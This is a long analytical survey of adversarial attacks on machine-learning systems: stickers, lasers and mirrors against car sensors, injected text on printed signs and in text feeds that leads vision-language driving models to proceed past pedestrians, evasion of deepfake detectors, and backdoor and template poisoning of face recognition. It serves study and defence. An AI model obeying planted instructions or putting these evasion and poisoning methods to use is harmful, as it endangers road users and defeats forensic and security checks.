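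They suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on commercial cars, but the table doesn't fit this very well, because the only car without such a memory resisted every attack and the only car that failed has one. Poor transfer from the surrogates is probably at least as important. An attacker who copied the car's own model would not have that problem.

The tests' limits also make the result less reassuring. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. For safety, the cars drove at only 5 miles an hour, which made each sign harder to hide because they had far more time to detect it than they would have at 30. On the other hand, the attack only had to change what the car displayed, and an attentive driver can still see the stop sign through the windscreen.

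### Lanes, lights and lasers

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys attacks on many targets besides signs. In one, researchers designed a road patch that looks like dirt and makes a lane-keeping system miscalculate the lane's position and steer left. The attacker only needs a printed surface, but has to lay it in a traffic lane and make it big enough to affect the camera's view of the road.

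Attacks that use light leave fewer traces. Some researchers bounced sunlight off a circular mirror so that a bright patch fell on a sign with a limit of 30 km/h, and a model then took the limit to be 80. Others used flickering LEDs that look steady to people but leave stripes in a camera's picture, because many cameras record an image line by line. Another attack uses reflective patches that look harmless by day and cause model errors only when headlights shine on them at night.

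A projector or screen can show a car something that isn't there, such as a pedestrian or a false speed limit. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto a track in front of small robot cars, and the cars steered strongly towards the lines. The cars moved at one to two metres a second and had a single camera and no defences, so the result is only weak evidence about real traffic.

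#### Deceiving lidar

Lidar times how long its laser pulses take to come back, so an attacker can send stronger pulses that the sensor registers as reflections. The attacker can use these pulses to make a nonexistent object appear or to overwrite the measurements of a real one so that it disappears.

Until recently, lidar spoofing was mostly a laboratory attack. Earlier experiments worked at 15 metres or less, against sensors that were still or moving very slowly. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) extended the range to 110 metres and the speed to 60 km/h. The equipment stood beside a straight, flat road. An infrared camera located the car's lidar by detecting its laser light, and a precise motor kept a set of attacking lasers aimed at it. The attack hid an object from the lidar at least 96% of the time until the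 car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at that speed.

Some newer lidars vary the interval between their pulses and ignore any reflection that doesn't match. Sato and colleagues defeated this defence by firing pulses so rapidly that some matched by chance. This attack stopped being fully successful once the car was 40 metres away, which might leave the car enough room to brake.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle running real self-driving software, and the vehicle drove into a mock car it had failed to detect. They report that they ran this test at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road. The high-speed experiments were separate from this crash, and no self-driving car crashed at 60 km/h in the study.

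*SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked lidar with lasers, misleading ground vehicles about their position by more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors and no electronics to send a lidar's beams in the wrong direction, which could hide an object or create a false one.

#### What a second sensor changes

In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on attacks like these and traced how a false measurement passes through the later stages of the system, including the step that combines data from the sensors. A fake car created with a laser has to be very close to cause emergency braking directly, but objects within 5 metres are difficult to fake on modern lidars. They think it more practical to create a fake car further away and move it towards the real one. The prediction software may then predict a collision, causing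 the real car to brake.

Combining sensors helps most when they measure the same thing in different ways. Lidar detects no body where a screen shows a pedestrian, and a patterned T-shirt doesn't change the body shape that lidar measures. But lidar is not much help with a disguised stop sign, because it measures the sign's shape and not what is printed on it. A stored map that lists the sign would be more useful.

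The designer also has to decide what the car does when its two sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors to hide an obstacle, but only one to make the car stop. If it brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide an obstacle, but the attacker has to fool both to make the car stop. No rule protects equally well against both attacks, and a car that ignores a real obstacle is usually more dangerous than one that stops for a false one.

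An attacker can also make false measurements agree across sensors. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack that adds false lidar points where they are consistent with the camera image. Its designers tested it on five models that combine the two sensors. Other researchers have 3D-printed objects that fool the camera and the lidar at the same time.

### Cars that read

Some newer driving systems use vision-language models, which take in pictures and reason about them in words, in the hope that they will cope better with unusual situations. But a model that can read may also follow instructions that somebody has written on a piece of paper.

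*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then chooses an action. In a typical scene, the car waits at a crossing while people walk in front of it, and somebody holds up a sign with an instruction to proceed.

Simple signs often failed. The model still stopped for the pedestrians when the sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed", but it chose to drive on when the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. They therefore used a language model to suggest phrases and a program to test combinations of phrase and colour, focusing the search on those that worked. They did not need to know the driving model's weights, but they assumed that the attacker could query it and knew its standing instructions.

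On pictures the program had not used in its search, DriveLM running on OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. The effect was much smaller with InternVL, an openly available model, where the figures were 51% with a sign and 33% without.

Burbano and colleagues also printed the signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car while another robot was in its way. GPT-4o output an instruction to drive on for 88% of pictures with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with it at the side, compared with 4% without a sign. One output included a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but still gave the instruction to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

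The wording of the signs mattered more than their design. Well-chosen phrases in plain colours, such as black on white, still worked in 66% of the driving scenes in which the attacker wanted the car to proceed. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby would understand.

These results are for research software and a toy-sized vehicle, and both models are now well behind the best. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) cites surveys listing more than 20 designs for such systems, with different sensors and language models, so success against one is weak evidence of success against another. A car could also have separate software that brakes for any obstacle, whatever the language model outputs. The attack is most worrying for designs in which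 no other system can override the language model.

### Breaking into the car

All of these attacks work from outside the car. To edit the camera's pictures, an attacker first has to break into the car's computer or internal network. As at a border gate, an intruder with that access would usually have simpler options.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain compared some of these options on their robot cars, assuming that the intruder was already inside the system and had full knowledge of the model. One attack used projected gradient descent to alter the pixels of each picture before the model received it. This disturbed the steering a lot, but the extra computation slowed the whole system down and made the attack easier to notice. Another attack replaced the steering command after the model had produced it. This gave the intruder strong and steady control, took almost no computation and required no knowledge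 of the model.

An intruder might still have reason to edit pixels if they could access the camera feed but not control the steering, or if they wanted a crash to look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

An intruder can also attack a driving system that uses a language model by feeding it malicious text. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) considers text that arrives through a hacked cloud service, a navigation app or a false user profile. In its test, an inserted sentence told the model to ignore everything else and reply with a single meaningless word, which often stopped it from producing sensible driving decisions. The attacker needs access only to something that supplies the model with text, not to the steering or the camera. Unlike a printed sign, the attack could also reach many cars at once.

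### Easier ways to cause trouble

Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can make a car miss a stop sign by covering the sign or knocking it down. An attacker can also stop a car by blocking the road. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't need to know anything about the model, and a cone costs much less than a laser that can follow a moving car.

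More sophisticated attacks make sense only for someone with a more specific aim. A pattern that fools only one maker's cars could suit someone who wants to damage that company, and the commercial tests suggest that patterns can be this selective, though mostly by accident. A laser lets the attacker target a single car. But someone who wants to hurt a particular person has many simpler ways to do it, and the laser attack requires a suitable stretch of road and some knowledge of the victim's lidar.

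Researchers carried out all the attacks on models described above, and investigators might not recognise a criminal one. A sticker may still be there after a crash, but a projected image or a laser pulse leaves nothing to find, and an attacker can take a printed sign away. Cars also make serious mistakes without any attacker. Gupta and Passerone mention the self-driving Uber that hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a laser attack that hid a pedestrian from a car could look much the same from the outside. The lack of attacks in crash reports is therefore stronger evidence that nobody has used stickers than that nobody has used projections or lasers.

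Most attacks on a car's machine learning model take far more skill than moving a cone and often achieve less, but printed text could be an exception. A sheet of paper with the right words is about as cheap as a cone, and it could make a car drive on when it should stop, which a cone can't do. The attacker would still have to find words that work on that particular car, but anyone who owns the same kind of car could test phrases on private land until one worked.

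## Digital attacks on detectors of fake and altered images

Someone who wants a fake image to pass as real can do all the work on a computer. They control every pixel in the file and can test it on any detector they have downloaded before anyone else sees it. If the detector flags the image, they can change it and try again.

The file reaches the detector just as the attacker saved it, unless a platform compresses or resizes it first. Tiny pixel changes can therefore survive, unlike at a border gate or beside a road.

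### Traces, and how attackers hide them

Some forensic traces come from the camera. Each pixel on a sensor responds to light slightly differently from its neighbours, and these differences stay much the same for years. If I₀ is the light that reaches a pixel, the camera records roughly

I = I₀(1 + K) + noise

where K is a small value that belongs to that pixel. To measure K, an analyst takes many photos from the same camera, filters out the visible scene and averages what remains. With 100 photos, the random noise shrinks to about a tenth, while K stays the same. The analyst can then look for the pattern in a suspect photo. If it is missing from one region, somebody may have pasted that region in.

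Compression leaves other traces. The JPEG format splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. If a photo was saved with a step of 5, the strengths are 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on. If someone then edits it and saves it again with a step of 3, these are rounded to 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24, 30 and so on, while other multiples of 3, such as 3, 12, 18 and 27, hardly ever occur. When the background of a photo has such gaps and a person in it doesn't, the person may come from another picture.

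Image generators leave traces too. Many build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several stages, which can produce a faint, regular pattern that people don't see but a neural network can learn to recognise.

Counter-forensics means erasing or imitating the traces that these detectors look for. Blurring, resizing or removing noise weakens most of them. A more careful forger can add a real camera's sensor pattern to a generated picture, or add a little noise to fill the gaps that double compression leaves. But hiding one trace can create another. Matthew Turek, who managed a media forensics programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, said at a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that editing software degrades a sensor's pattern but sometimes leaves a fingerprint of its own. He added that analysts can often still identify the camera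 after some compression.

All of this requires the forger to know which traces matter, but in a gradient attack on a neural network, the forger can calculate which pixels to change without knowing what the network has learned to look for.

### Carlini and Farid's attacks

In early 2020, Twitter verified the account of Andrew Walz, a candidate for the US Congress whom a 17-year-old had invented. His portrait came from a website that generates faces. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, ran the portrait through one of the best detectors of the time, which gave it a score of 87% for being fake. After they altered the portrait imperceptibly, the detector gave it a score of 99% for being real.

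They measured their attacks by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows how the share of fakes that a detector catches rises with the share of real photos that it wrongly flags, as the operator lowers the threshold. The area under it has a simple meaning:

AUC = probability that a random fake gets a higher "fake" score than a random real photo

(with ties counting as half). A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

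| Attack | Access to the detector | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change pixels by at most one brightness step | Full | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
| Paste the same small, visible patch on every fake | Full | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Adjust the generator so that all its pictures pass | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Prepare one-step changes on another detector | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

An AUC of 0.0005 means that the detector rated the altered fake as more likely to be genuine than the real photo in all but one of every 2,000 pairs. The platform couldn't fix this by reversing the detector's outputs, because it would then flag real photos and let through unaltered fakes.

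For the attack without access to the target detector, Carlini and Farid trained their own smaller detector and altered the fakes to fool it. This detector was worse than the target, with an AUC of only 0.85, but the changes still worked on the target and lowered its AUC to 0.22. Carlini and Farid call this attack the most realistic of the set. However, they trained their detector on images from the same generator as the target's training images, and an attacker facing a platform's private filter might not know which generators its developers had used. The AUC also averages over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how many fakes would pass at the threshold a platform chose.

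Half of the fakes got past the detector after the attacker changed 1% of their pixels by one brightness step. Fooling the detector took changes roughly ten times smaller than those needed to fool a model that recognises ordinary objects, probably because the traces it relied on were also tiny. In the first version of the attack, the changes were so small that rounding the pixels to whole numbers when saving the file destroyed them.

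### Does an attack on one detector work on another?

Two years earlier, Barni, Kallas and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite conclusion about transfer in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018). They tested networks that detect resizing or median filtering. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, which smooths away other traces of editing. They prepared attacks on one network and tried them on another with different training photos, a different design or both. The attacks almost always fooled the network they were made for and usually failed on the other.

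However, the attacks transferred between detectors much more often in some cases than in others. With the stronger setting of one attack, 69% of the altered pictures that fooled a resizing detector trained on photos from ordinary cameras also fooled one trained on phone photos, but only 0.2% transferred in the other direction. For median filtering, the stronger attack transferred in 85% of cases to a network trained on other photos and in 82.5% to a network of another design. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (2020) overstates these results by summarising them as proof that such attacks do not transfer.

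The attack failed partly because it stopped as soon as it had fooled the first network. A picture that only just crosses one network's boundary between "edited" and "unedited" may well not cross another's. Changing the picture more, so that it goes further past the boundary, gives the attacker a better chance of fooling both networks, but the changes can become visible. Barni and colleagues noticed artefacts in smooth areas of the picture at their stronger setting.

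*RAID*, a test set for detectors of generated images, uses larger changes prepared on several detectors at once. To build it, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) altered each picture in ten steps, using the gradient of the average error of seven detectors. Before releasing the set, they also tried attacks prepared on a single detector and attacks prepared on six detectors and tested on the seventh. The table gives the AUC for four of the seven detectors when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels. Two are built on CLIP, a widely used model trained to match pictures with captions. The other two are convolutional networks, an older design that detects patterns in small neighbourhoods of pixels.

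| Attack prepared on | CLIP detector A | CLIP detector B | Convolutional detector C | Convolutional detector D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP detector A | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Convolutional detector C | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The six detectors other than the target | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

An attack prepared on one detector worked very well against detectors in the same family but barely affected at least one detector outside it. The attacks prepared on six detectors worked on all the targets, so an attacker who can download a varied collection of detectors doesn't need to know which family the target belongs to.

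These figures make the attack look somewhat stronger than it would be in use. Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the real photos to make them look fake, which lowers the AUC further, but a forger has no control over other people's photos. A change of 16 steps also measurably damages the picture, and Eddoubi and colleagues do not claim that people would fail to notice it.

Newer detectors that were not used to build the set did worse on it by widely varying amounts. The AUC fell by 20% to 25% for three of them, from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID, and from 0.93 to 0.34 for DDA. In a small test of two commercial services with 50 altered fakes, Sightengine's detection rate fell from 66% to zero and Hive's from 60% to 44%.

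Attacks can therefore transfer between forensic detectors, and keeping a model secret gives less protection than the 2018 results suggested. It still gives some, because an attacker can't be sure beforehand that a particular file will pass unless the service lets them submit it and see the result, or submit enough files to copy the model.

### Detectors on pictures from the internet

Many detectors perform poorly even on fakes that nobody has optimised to fool them. Before attacking seven detectors, Eddoubi and colleagues had to retrain four of them because the published versions performed so poorly on the unaltered test pictures.

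*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service for journalists and fact-checkers. Three open-source detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on the test sets from their original papers, but only 0.52 to 0.56 on the flagged images, hardly better than guessing. The best commercial detector did much better, with 82% accuracy. It was almost always right when it called an image fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. People tend to send a checking service the pictures they can't judge for themselves, so these images are harder to judge than an average day's uploads.

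In October 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues published *WildAIGC-Bench*, a test with 600 fakes that had circulated online and 638 real photos of similar subjects. They followed news reports, fact-checks and posts about public events, and included a fake only if they found evidence of how someone had made or altered it.

| Systems | Fakes caught | Real photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten image detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% |
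| Six language models specialised in forensics, average | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Eight general-purpose models that accept pictures, average | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| The best single system, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |

Of the ten image detectors, the one that did best on older tests averaged 95% balanced accuracy on them but scored 60.6% on these pictures. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photos accepted.

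Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case that Yu and colleagues took from a Chinese newspaper, someone had deleted two parked vehicles from a photo and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. For 17 of the 20 edits with a known original, most systems accepted both versions.

General-purpose models did better partly because they use other kinds of evidence. One rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire on the grounds that the sign had survived the wildfire. But some of this evidence is easy to remove. When Yu and colleagues cropped posts to show only the picture, the share of fakes that the general-purpose models caught fell by 12.8 percentage points, because the crop sometimes cut off a generator's watermark or a caption that gave the false story away. Their training data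 may also have included some of the fakes and articles debunking them, so the models might do worse on new fakes.

### Ordinary processing may be enough

A forger has little reason to use a gradient-based attack on a detector that already misses most fakes. Carlini and Farid made this point in 2020, when detectors did much better on their test images. They noted that resizing, cropping or recompressing fake images often lowers a detector's detection rate by more than ten percentage points.

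They also pointed out that a forger rarely needs one particular picture. Any realistic portrait would have done for Andrew Walz. If a detector catches a share r of fakes and each new picture has an independent chance of passing, the forger needs on average

1/(1 − r)

attempts. At 90% that is ten uploads, and at the 60% that Gemini-3.8-Flash managed it is two and a half. Even ten uploads take only a few minutes.

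Sharing a picture online can unintentionally damage the traces that detectors rely on. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images through services such as WhatsApp, Instagram and X, two to six times each. Afterwards, 14 of 17 detectors caught fewer fakes. For three of them, the share of fakes caught fell by 72, 80 and 97 percentage points. Others, including two that rely on how a diffusion model would remove noise from the picture, still caught about 90%.

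Deliberate processing also takes little skill now. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WildFakeToolBench*, collected advice from public web pages and had a language model turn it into 156 small image-processing programs, without tuning any of them against a detector. Across six detectors, the best program for each got 25% to 100% of the fakes that the detector had previously caught past it, while the average program got only 3% to 23% through. These rates overstate how often a single try would work, because each program had five tries at a picture with different settings and one success was enough. A forger who can't see the detector's answers would not know which program to choose.

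Optimised changes to an image fool detectors far more effectively than random noise of similar strength. When Eddoubi and colleagues added random noise within the same limits as their attack, the AUC fell by 10% to 16%, while the attack lowered it by 65% to 87%. Ordinary JPEG compression reduced the attack's effect on three CLIP-based detectors from between 87% and 98% to between 45% and 67%, but hardly weakened it on the convolutional detectors. A forger could include compression in the optimisation, much as designers of road-sign attacks include distance and lighting, though Eddoubi and colleagues expect this to make the attack transfer less well to other detectors.

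It makes sense for most forgers to try the fake as it is, then resize or recompress it, then try a different fake. An optimised attack is worth the effort when one particular picture has to pass, it has to look good, and the forger knows or can guess which detector will be used. Those conditions might hold for a forged document in an insurance claim, but usually not for one picture in a stream of propaganda.

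### Photographing a screen

A forger can also attack a forensics tool physically, by showing the fake on a good screen or printing it, and then photographing it. The new picture has the sensor pattern, noise and compression of a real camera, and loses much of the generator's faint pattern. If the detector has in effect learned to recognize pictures taken by a camera, it would be correct to classify this one as a camera picture, even though what it shows is fake. At the 2018 workshop, Hany Farid called this a rebroadcast attack and warned that it also threatens systems that secure a picture from the moment of capture.

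Recapture works against many detectors. Li, Wang and colleagues recaptured their images by scanning prints and by photographing prints, screens and projections. Afterwards, 16 of the 17 detectors caught fewer fakes. The two diffusion-based detectors that had coped well with social media went from catching about 90% of fakes to catching 1.4% and 0.05%. They classified almost every image as real, so they still accepted nearly every real photo. One detector, AIDE, lost only two or three percentage points, probably because it also uses the content of the picture. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) describes a newer detector, whose detection rate on the same collection fell from 76.7% to 45.4% after recapture.

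Photographing a screen reduces image quality and the forger's control over the result. It can add moiré (wavy bands where the screen's grid and the sensor's grid interfere), soft edges and uneven brightness, which are also traces that a detector can use. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) describes a network that detects these traces to stop people forwarding photos of confidential images displayed on a screen. It was 98.9% accurate on its developers' own test pictures but still had trouble with good photos of modern OLED screens.

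Recapture, such as photographing a screen, is also only weak evidence of a fake, because people often photograph slides, televisions and newspapers. A platform that blocked every recaptured picture would annoy many honest users, but an investigator who detects recapture can ask for the original file.

### Making a real photo look fake

An attacker may instead want a real image to be classified as fake. A politician might want voters to think that an embarrassing photo was AI-generated, or an abuser might want the police to dismiss a picture of a real victim as synthetic.

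Carlini and Farid found it harder to make a real photo pass for a fake than to hide a fake. They had to change nearly 7% of the pixels before the detector classified half of the real photos as fake, but only 1% before it classified half of the fakes as real. An easier method requires no gradient. *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* (2024) describes passing a real photo through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. The result looks almost the same, but the generator has produced every pixel, so the picture carries the generator's traces instead of the camera's. The researchers also trained a two-stage detector that can distinguish such a copy from both an untouched photo and a picture generated from text.

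Someone who only wants to cast doubt on a real photo may not have to alter it. The ten image detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* wrongly flag between 1.7% and 26% of real photos as fake. If their errors were independent, at least one would flag a given real photo about 72% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same pictures, but a person who tries enough detectors has a fair chance of finding one that flags the photo.

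The photographer can often refute the claim by producing the original file and the pictures taken just before and after it. A forger who generated the scene has no such files unless they forge those too.

### After the picture is out

A forger can't improve a published file once other people have copies, but analysts can examine it for years with detectors that did not exist when it was made, including ones retrained on newer fakes. Carlini and Farid therefore expect the forger to have the advantage over hours or days and the defender to have it over months or years. They add that half of the attention a tweet gets comes within minutes, so a later finding that an image is fake may not undo much of the harm.

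Using several detectors seems to make the forger's position much worse. Suppose that a file has a 0.7 chance of evading each of five detectors. If these chances are independent, the probability that it evades all five is

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Transfer is exactly what makes them dependent. As a simple illustration, suppose that in a share c of cases all five detectors respond to the file in the same way, and in the rest they respond independently. The probability of evading all five is then

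0.7c + 0.7⁵(1 − c)

which is about 0.43 when c is one half, and 0.7 when c is 1. A forger who prepares the file on a varied set of detectors is in effect trying to raise c.

Detectors share weaknesses even without an attack. If the ten image detectors in *WildAIGC-Bench* made their errors independently, about 23 of the 600 fakes (3.8%) would get past all ten, but 94 did. For 222 of the fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 systems missed the fake. Adding detectors also adds false alarms. Five detectors that each flag 5% of real photos would together flag up to 23% of them if the operator acted on any single alarm.

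Adding a different kind of evidence helps more. Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 45 of the 94 fakes that all the image detectors had missed. Turek's programme combined digital traces with physical ones, such as shadows and reflections, and with checks on whether the picture fitted other information about the place and time. Farid demonstrated the physical checks on a video in which an eagle seems to pick up a child in a park. A straight line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the sun, so all such lines in one frame should lead to the same position. The lines for the eagle and the child did not match those for the rest of the scene, because someone had added both by computer.

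An attack that fools a neural network by changing pixels by a few brightness steps doesn't move the shadows in an image, so an examiner can still check whether they are consistent. A forger who knows about this check can draw the shadows correctly, and image generators may learn to do so without being trained specifically for it. But the forger has to get every physical detail of this kind right in advance, without knowing which ones an examiner will check.

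Human analysts can also look for an image's source. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, analysts searched for earlier copies of each image, compared it with any original they found, read what fact-checkers had written, and then looked for impossible anatomy and other signs of generation. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* estimates that analysts are right at least 90% of the time, because the labels matched in 91% of the images that two people checked. Agreement isn't quite the same as accuracy, since both people can make the same mistake. The analysts could also answer "unknown", and the test set left those images out. Still, in none of the 269 double-checked images did one person answer "real" and the other "fake".

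#### A platform and a court

A social media platform can't do this for each upload. It has to decide within seconds, usually from the file alone, and keep its false-alarm rate very low. At Gemini-3.8-Flash's false-alarm rate of 1.6%, a platform that received ten million real photos a day would wrongly flag about 160,000 of them. Raising the threshold would reduce that number but let more fakes through. A forger who needs only a few hours of attention may only have to get past this one automatic check.

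A court has months, and it can order people to hand over the original file, the camera or the phone, and question whoever took the picture, so an attack that fools a detector completely may achieve very little. A court also needs more than a score from the detector. *Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Lorch, Scheler and Riess, examines a draft of the EU's AI Act. The draft classed systems that police use to assess evidence or detect deepfakes as high-risk. It required these systems to withstand misleading inputs and to let a person interpret their output and decide to ignore it. The paper suggests detectors that report how uncertain they are, or that rely on a few traces an expert can explain. Detectors that rely on explainable traces work well when the traces are strong, but much less well when compression has weakened them.

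An expert witness also needs an error rate that applies to the picture in question. The witness can't quote one rate for a detector with 95% balanced accuracy on laboratory pictures and 61% on fakes from the internet, and nobody has measured its error rate on pictures altered specifically to fool it. Lorch and colleagues warn that mistakes matter well before a trial, because a false lead during an investigation can result in measures that restrict a suspect's basic rights. At that stage, investigators may be deciding nearly as quickly as a platform does, with only a copy that has been through several phones.

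## Data poisoning and models that keep learning

Data poisoning changes the model, while someone who wears a mask, alters a road sign or edits a picture has to fool a model that is already trained. Raff and colleagues rated poisoning unrealistic for an average company, but the difficulty depends on how the model gets its training data. An attacker can tamper with the data at the developer, contribute to data the developer gathers from the public, or steer the updates of a model that keeps learning.

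| Route | What the attacker needs | Who decides the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering at the developer | An insider, a break-in, or control of a firm that supplies data or labels | Often the attacker |
| Contributing to public data | A good guess about where the developer collects data, and examples that get past its filters | Usually the developer |
| Steering an online update | Repeated access to a system in use, and inputs that it accepts | Nobody; the system assumes that whatever it accepts is genuine |

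Developers can freeze a model, so that it doesn't change between releases, and sign it by using a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents. The device won't run any file whose code doesn't match its contents. Freezing the model and any stored references rules out attacks through online updates, because nothing that happens in use can change them. Neither freezing nor signing protects against poisoned training data, because a developer who hasn't noticed the poison will give the resulting model a valid signature.

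### Moving a stored face

A face-recognition system on a phone or at an office door compares each face it sees with a template, which is one or more lists of numbers computed from pictures of the authorised person. Faces change as people age, grow beards or start wearing glasses, so some systems keep updating the template with pictures taken during everyday use. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which can add a picture after a successful match, or after a failed match if the user promptly enters the right passcode. Windows Hello asks for a PIN or password before any update, which makes the template much harder for a stranger to influence.

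An attacker can exploit automatic updates by presenting a series of faces, each a little less like the owner and a little more like himself. Suppose that a system moves its template a fraction 0.1 of the way towards every sample it accepts. It accepts samples within a distance of 0.4, and the attacker's face is 1.0 away. His best sample lies exactly at the limit, in the direction of his own face, and moves the template by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. His bare face will pass once the template is within 0.4 of it, so he needs at least

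(1.0 − 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4) = 15

accepted samples.

Each genuine login by the owner reverses some of the attacker's progress. If the template has drifted by a distance d, the login pulls it back by 0.1 × d. An attacker who gets in one sample for every genuine login can never push the drift beyond 0.4, and his face doesn't match until the drift reaches 0.6. If he gets samples in faster than that, the owner's face stops matching when the drift passes 0.4, before the attacker's face starts to match. An owner who can't log in will probably enrol again and undo the attack.

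Systems that store every accepted sample are more vulnerable, because the owner still matches the old samples and notices nothing. If such a system compares each visitor with the nearest stored sample, the attacker needs to add only two samples. He places one at 0.4 and the next at 0.8, and his own face is then only 0.2 from a stored sample.

Lovisotto and colleagues found much the same pattern with real face-recognition networks. They gave each victim a template of ten photos and tested 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. The attacker had one photo of the victim and knew the network and the update rule, but not the stored template. A program designed coloured glasses that shifted the attacker's face by the right amount for each step. The attack counted as a success if the system then accepted more than half of the attacker's pictures without glasses.

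| How the system compares faces | Success after 1 sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of all stored samples | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| With the nearest stored sample | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| With a learned boundary around the samples | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The ranges cover three networks, and the counts include samples the system rejected. The system still recognised the owner almost as well as before.

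When the attacker had to design the glasses on a surrogate model, the success rate fell to around 15%. In most of the failures, the system accepted none of the attacker's samples. The attacker could also calibrate the attack by practising on the target system with other people's faces, which he might not be able to do in practice. Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to photos digitally, so the results leave out the printing and lighting errors that make such glasses less reliable when someone wears them in front of a camera.

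They also propose a defence that compares the directions of successive updates. All the attacker's samples have to pull the template towards his face, whereas genuine samples vary in different directions. The system can compute the direction of each update from the owner's average and measure the angle between one update and the next. By the second sample, this check had caught more than 99% of attacks. It also flagged about 5% to 8% of genuine updates, and up to 15% when the owner was wearing glasses, but a false alarm does little harm because the system only skips an update. The attackers in this test did not try to vary their direction, so an attacker who knew about the check might do better.

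None of this works at an ordinary passport gate, because crossings don't change the photo on the passport's chip. The fraction in the calculation is therefore 0 instead of 0.1, and no number of visits would move the template. The threshold can change in response to live data if the authority follows Frontex's advice, but a few travellers would hardly affect an error rate measured over thousands of crossings.

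Gates that recognise people without a passport need a stored photo of each traveller. If the operator replaced this photo after every crossing to keep it recent, an attacker could change it little by little, although he would have to pass the gate each time. The operator can prevent this by always comparing travellers with the original photo as well as the latest one.

### A pair of glasses as a key

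An attacker who poisons the training data of a face-recognition model doesn't need to visit the gate until the day of the attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an insider on a company's data-collection team who knows nothing about the model and can add only a few pictures. The insider adds photos of various people wearing a certain pair of glasses and labels them all as the same person, such as an employee with access to every room. The glasses then trigger a backdoor in the trained model.

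When Chen and colleagues added 57 such pictures to about 600,000 and put the glasses on test photos digitally, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary photos stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as without the poison. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor. The trigger could be an ordinary pair from a shop, and anybody could wear it, whereas attackers design printed frames for one wearer and one target.

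Real glasses were less reliable. Five people posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, each from five angles. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for two people to pass in every photo, but the other three still failed in some photos after 200. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned pictures, everyone passed in at least one of their five photos.

Fifty-seven poisoned pictures are fewer than one in 10,000 of the 600,000 in the dataset, but they would make up about a tenth of the training photos for an average target, since the dataset contained about 1,280 people with an average of roughly 470 photos each. The attack is therefore less subtle than its share of the whole dataset suggests. A reviewer who looked through one person's photos would have a fair chance of noticing that some of them showed other people.

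The attack also wouldn't work the same way at a passport gate. Like Sharif and colleagues, Chen and colleagues attacked a model that picks a name from a list, and a passport holder is probably not on that list. A backdoor might make the model produce nearly the same set of numbers for everyone wearing the glasses, but this would help an impostor only if the passport photo also showed the glasses.

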